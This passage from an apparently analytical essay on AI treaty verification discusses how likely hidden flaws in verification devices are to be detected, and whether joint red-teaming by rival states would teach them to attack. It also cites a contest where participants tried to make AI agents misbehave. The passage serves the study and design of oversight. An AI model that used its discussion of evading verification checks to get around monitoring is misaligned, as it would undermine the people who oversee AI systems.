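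B could similarly protect its source by using what it knows to direct another check. It could request an inspection of a particular laboratory, challenge one of A's old records, or ask A a precise question under the agreement. B could show others any evidence this uncovered, but A might guess why B had chosen so well. If B keeps the secret to protect its source, π doesn't rise. If B has a 30 per cent chance of learning about the flaw and would reveal it 40 per cent of the time, its spying adds only 12 percentage points to π.

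Several weak checks might be enough when combined. If the parallel tests, test flaws, records and human sources each independently had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a hidden flaw, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. With that chance of detection, the modest reward of 0.3 described earlier would be just enough to persuade a state to report. In practice, the checks would often fail together. For example, a small, disciplined group that finds a flaw outside the official tests and never uses it could evade all four checks.

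### Does joint testing teach rivals to attack?

Red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, already test AI verification technology, though public accounts don't describe rival states doing this together. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the engineering company Amodo describes its own pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. A treaty test would need the same independence from the developer. Amodo's paper is the developers' own account and covers a single government-funded team, so it is weak evidence of how rival states would behave.

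Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the technology, then having the best available attackers red-team it before mass production. They suggest an international contest organised by NIST, the US standards agency, or tests by intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies probably have the most skill, but they have the strongest motive to hide what they find. A contest might attract people who would rather win a prize than hide a flaw.

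A 2025 contest shows how governments can share the judging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants spent about a month trying to make AI agents misbehave. Automated systems judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes could review appeals. A treaty contest would also need an appeals process, because states would argue about whether two reports described the same flaw. However, Britain and the United States are close allies, and the contest tested AI agents rather than verification devices.

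*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an example of cooperation between rivals. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Joint red teaming involves showing the other side how to fool the instruments, which neither side had to do in that experiment.

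The obvious danger is that each state learns new ways to attack. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could guide evaders. Baker and colleagues worry similarly about publishing technical details, and suggest that the parties open some mechanisms to public scrutiny and keep others confidential. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that cooperation can expose sensitive information and give a rival opportunities to plant back doors. It still considers verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research.

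If the parties repair a flaw before they install the device, knowing about the flaw gives a rival little help against that device. The lasting danger is that the rival learns a technique it can use elsewhere, since a method for extracting a key from a treaty chip might also work on chips in military equipment. The state with better specialists would reveal more techniques than it learned. The sealed lists should therefore describe each flaw well enough for others to reproduce and repair it, but not how the team searched for it or what tools it built. Separate national teams suit this rule better than mixed ones, whose members would watch one another work. Mixed teams make it harder to hide a discovery, so the parties could use them after opening the lists, and only on parts made for the treaty.

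These precautions would make joint testing worthwhile for new, purpose-built devices, since the rival's intelligence service would attack them anyway and would otherwise keep everything it found secret. The objection is much more serious for commercial chips already in use, because opening the lists could show both states how to exploit a hardware flaw that might take 18 months to remove. For those chips, the neutral flaw office should compare the lists itself, send the details only to the repair team, and give the two governments no more than an alert.
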